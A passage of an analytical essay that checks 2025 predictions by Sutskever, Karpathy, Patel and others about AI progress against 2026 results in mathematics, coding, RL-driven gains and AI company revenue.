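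Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team on 19 May 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He was still an independent researcher when he announced his change of mind in January and February, so those statements are better evidence than his later ones. His June remark that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" was about Claude Fable 5, his employer's new model.

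### Results in mathematics and physics

In 2026, AI helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, although people's role in the work varied. If current methods had petered out soon after Sutskever's interview, the year would have brought only small improvements.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was written in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz notes in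 *AI #196* (2026). The first version was about 230 times as long as the shortened one, a far more extreme case of the wordiness Karpathy had complained about.

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). If all of them ran throughout, that equals about a century of continuous work by one agent.

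How much humans contributed to that proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a plan that people had already found promising, which is a smaller achievement than finding the plan. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, also made with heavy help from AI, that blow-up can happen with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed that proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity…* (November 2026).

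On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the result. OpenAI credits its models, but how much people steered them is less clear than it was for the Riemann hypothesis.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers had first been marked wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes. People mainly contributed by choosing the problems and defining them precisely, which can be a large part of research.

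### What success on checkable problems shows

These results are strong evidence against an early plateau but weaker evidence against the critics' other claims, because in every case a proof checker or a known answer could show whether the model had succeeded.

Karpathy had predicted success of this kind on 16 November 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4.5. In a post that Willison reproduces, he wrote that the best predictor of whether AI could learn a task was whether the task was verifiable. A model can practise a task if it can restart it as often as needed, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one. Writing proofs in Lean meets all three conditions. This forecast has held up better than what he told Patel about agents a month earlier.

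In April 2026 Karpathy used the same idea to explain why OpenAI's best coding model could reorganize an entire code base while its free voice mode still got simple questions wrong. He added that businesses pay more for coding, so more of the staff work on it. Willison pointed out that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But in an interview with Sequoia that month, summarized in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy also said that the steepest gains had come in verifiable work and that other abilities were still uneven.

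Sutton's position is almost untouched, because he had already made an exception for mathematics.

The proofs provide some evidence of generalization. A model can't learn to prove an open conjecture from rewards for proving it, because every attempt scores zero until the first success. The skills it used must have come from solving other problems, so they transferred at least within mathematics. This also counts against Karpathy's remark that agents are poor at going beyond what exists on the internet. Sutskever, though, worried about wider transfer, such as from programming contests to good judgement in everyday programming. He also worried about how much practice models need, and a century of agent time on one problem doesn't suggest that they now need less.

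Willison gives an example of work that no program can grade. In September he reassured an audience that only people could still design an enjoyable game. Weeks later, he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game he was developing "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing new features and adjusting the balance of play, and he found the result "deeply entertaining". This contradicted his own public prediction, although it is one programmer's opinion of his own game, and some aspects of game balance can be measured.

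### Dividing up the gains

The critics claimed that more RL would not be enough *by itself*, so it matters how much of 2026's progress came from RL. Developers were also improving pretraining, letting models reason for longer and finding new methods, such as ways to run thousands of agents together. They don't publish full details of how they train their models, and Ord noted in 2025 that companies often treat even the training curves of their best models as confidential.

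Complete records would not fully solve the problem, because the ingredients affect one another. Suppose these were a model's scores on some test:

| | Without RL | With RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old base model | 10% | 40% |
| New base model | 20% | 80% |

The total gain is 70 points. If the developer adds RL first, RL contributes 30 points and the new base model contributes 40. If the developer changes the base model first, the base model contributes 10 points and RL contributes 60. RL's share is therefore 43% or 86% depending on the order, and both calculations are correct. Four ingredients can be added in 24 different orders. A company could measure all the combinations by training many versions of a model and testing them with the same allowance for reasoning, but outsiders have only the finished products.

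In a May 2026 talk, Willison linked the improvement in coding agents to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 running, as quoted in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes via Simon Willison* (2026). Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, also recalled that the title of best model changed hands five times in November 2025 among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This timing fits his explanation, since companies that had all adopted the same kind of training might well improve at about the same time, but they might also do so because they copy one another.

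Karpathy also gave RL much credit. In his review of the year, which Willison (2025) quotes, he called training with verifiable rewards the "de facto new major stage" and said that models trained this way had spontaneously developed strategies that look like reasoning. That fits his October view that RL was terrible but better than everything before it.

Patel thinks the main cause was data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he treats RL as a way to produce more data by using computation until a checker approves an answer, then training the model on that answer. His evidence is that openly available models lag the best private ones by only about four months. Rivals can get data by questioning a company's model and training on its replies, but they can't get its training tricks that way. He argues that rivals would find it harder to catch up if the tricks mattered most.

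That argument is weaker than it looks, because tricks also spread between companies. Patel himself suggested in December that rumours, reverse engineering and hiring from competitors might keep the companies close together. If Raschka is right about OpenAI's base models, something besides RL also improved.

Ord's forecast of another jump or two can't be properly tested either, because of the same lack of information. Models have clearly improved a great deal since GPT-5, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much more RL they received or how much of the improvement came from it. His warning about a millionfold increase is also untested, because no company could have multiplied its training compute by a million in a year. His October 2025 suggestion that the field might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence now looks too pessimistic, given the progress in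 pretraining.

### Patel's four orders of magnitude

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so customers would spend trillions on AI that could do their work. He put the laboratories' revenue at "4 orders of magnitude off", or 10,000 times too low, and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as people.

The 2026 revenue figures come from Anthropic's securities filing, as reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), and from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The comparison with wages uses $30 trillion as a mid-range value for "tens of trillions".

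| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Both, multiplied by four | About $20 billion | $108 billion |
| $30 trillion divided by that | About 1,500 | About 280 |
| Orders of magnitude | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Patel's figure was too large even when he wrote it. If revenue of $20 billion were 10,000 times too low, knowledge workers would have to earn $200 trillion a year, well above the world's annual output at market prices. The gap was closer to a factor of 1,000, and including other AI companies would make it smaller. The totals are approximate because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI doesn't, as Axios described in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

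A bigger flaw in his inference from revenue to ability is that competition between AI companies can push prices well below what customers would be willing to pay. If AI did all knowledge work for a hundredth of the usual wages, the companies' revenue would be two orders of magnitude below those wages, even though their models could do all the work. Present revenue is only a little further below wages than that, and nobody thinks AI does all knowledge work today, so the revenue gap is a poor measure of how much AI can do.

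Patel's claim that weak models, rather than slow adoption, were limiting revenue fared better. He called the slow-adoption explanation "cope", pointing out that companies hire and train new people all the time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue then rose twelvefold in the year its coding agents became reliable, so businesses evidently could adopt AI quickly once it did something they wanted.

They did so before models could learn on the job, which Patel had considered essential for most work. By June 2026 he had adjusted his view, writing that the laboratories' revenue suggested there was "enormous value" in training common tasks into models, even without human-like learning. He also offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because their work regularly involves problems unlike those in the training data.

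His forecast of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 now looks cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue had just grown more than fivefold in one year, and would need to grow by only 23% a year to reach $200 billion a year by the start of 2030. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and over $65 billion in July, and cited an estimate of $100 billion for the end of the year. Growth could still fall too low to meet the forecast, since OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

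For now, the companies' accounts fit Sutskever's remark about revenue without profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second, and OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. But Sutskever was describing companies whose models had stopped pulling ahead of one another's. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, which a company may sign because it is growing quickly.

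### Why "something will be missing" is hard to refute

Sutskever's clarified claim is compatible with almost any result short of general intelligence. A model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still lack what he has in mind. He won't say publicly what that is, so nobody can check whether a new model has it.

Sutskever's claim that an idea is missing would be confirmed if SSI showed that some new principle made models learn as efficiently as people. Failing to find such a principle would not refute the claim. The clearest refutation would be a general intelligence built with the methods of 2025, but developers change their methods constantly. If a system in 2028 could learn any job, Sutskever's supporters could argue, perhaps correctly, that some change made in 2027 was the missing idea.

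In his December essay, Patel defended people who keep moving the goalposts for AGI. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that his old idea of what work requires had been too narrow. That is a reasonable way to learn from a failed expectation, but it becomes less reasonable when a person knows in advance that no result will satisfy them. Patel came close to this when he predicted that by 2030 there would be good progress on continual learning and he would still say that AI needed "X, Y, and Z".

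Unlike Sutskever, he gave a checkable standard, the complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He abandoned the forecast long before its date. On 13 November 2026 he said he expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in every field by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with X, Y and Z.

He also predicted that in 2026 a laboratory would release something "which they call continual learning". This forecast has a different weakness, because a company could fulfil it by giving that name to a feature that only stores notes. He did expect the release to be real progress, but thought a system that learns as well as a person does might take another five to ten years.

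Sutskever's example of a student who needed only 100 hours of practice suggests a better test of what he thinks is missing. Researchers could invent a programming language or a complicated game after a model's training had ended, give the model and some people the same 100 hours with it, and compare their skill on new problems. The model could not use thousands of parallel copies or a purpose-built set of training tasks. If it did as well as the people across many such subjects, the claim that models generalize dramatically worse than people would be wrong, regardless of which undisclosed principle Sutskever had in mind.

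Robots may provide an earlier test. Patel argued in December that the problem lies in learning, because a person can quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control, while companies have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. In an episode that Patel released on 27 November 2026, Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If a robot did this after training on recordings from thousands of homes, Erdil's prediction would be correct, but Patel's complaint would still stand. If it learned the job from a few hours of practice, that would be evidence against both Patel and Sutskever, who had said that teaching a robot a new skill that quickly in the real world seemed "very out of reach".
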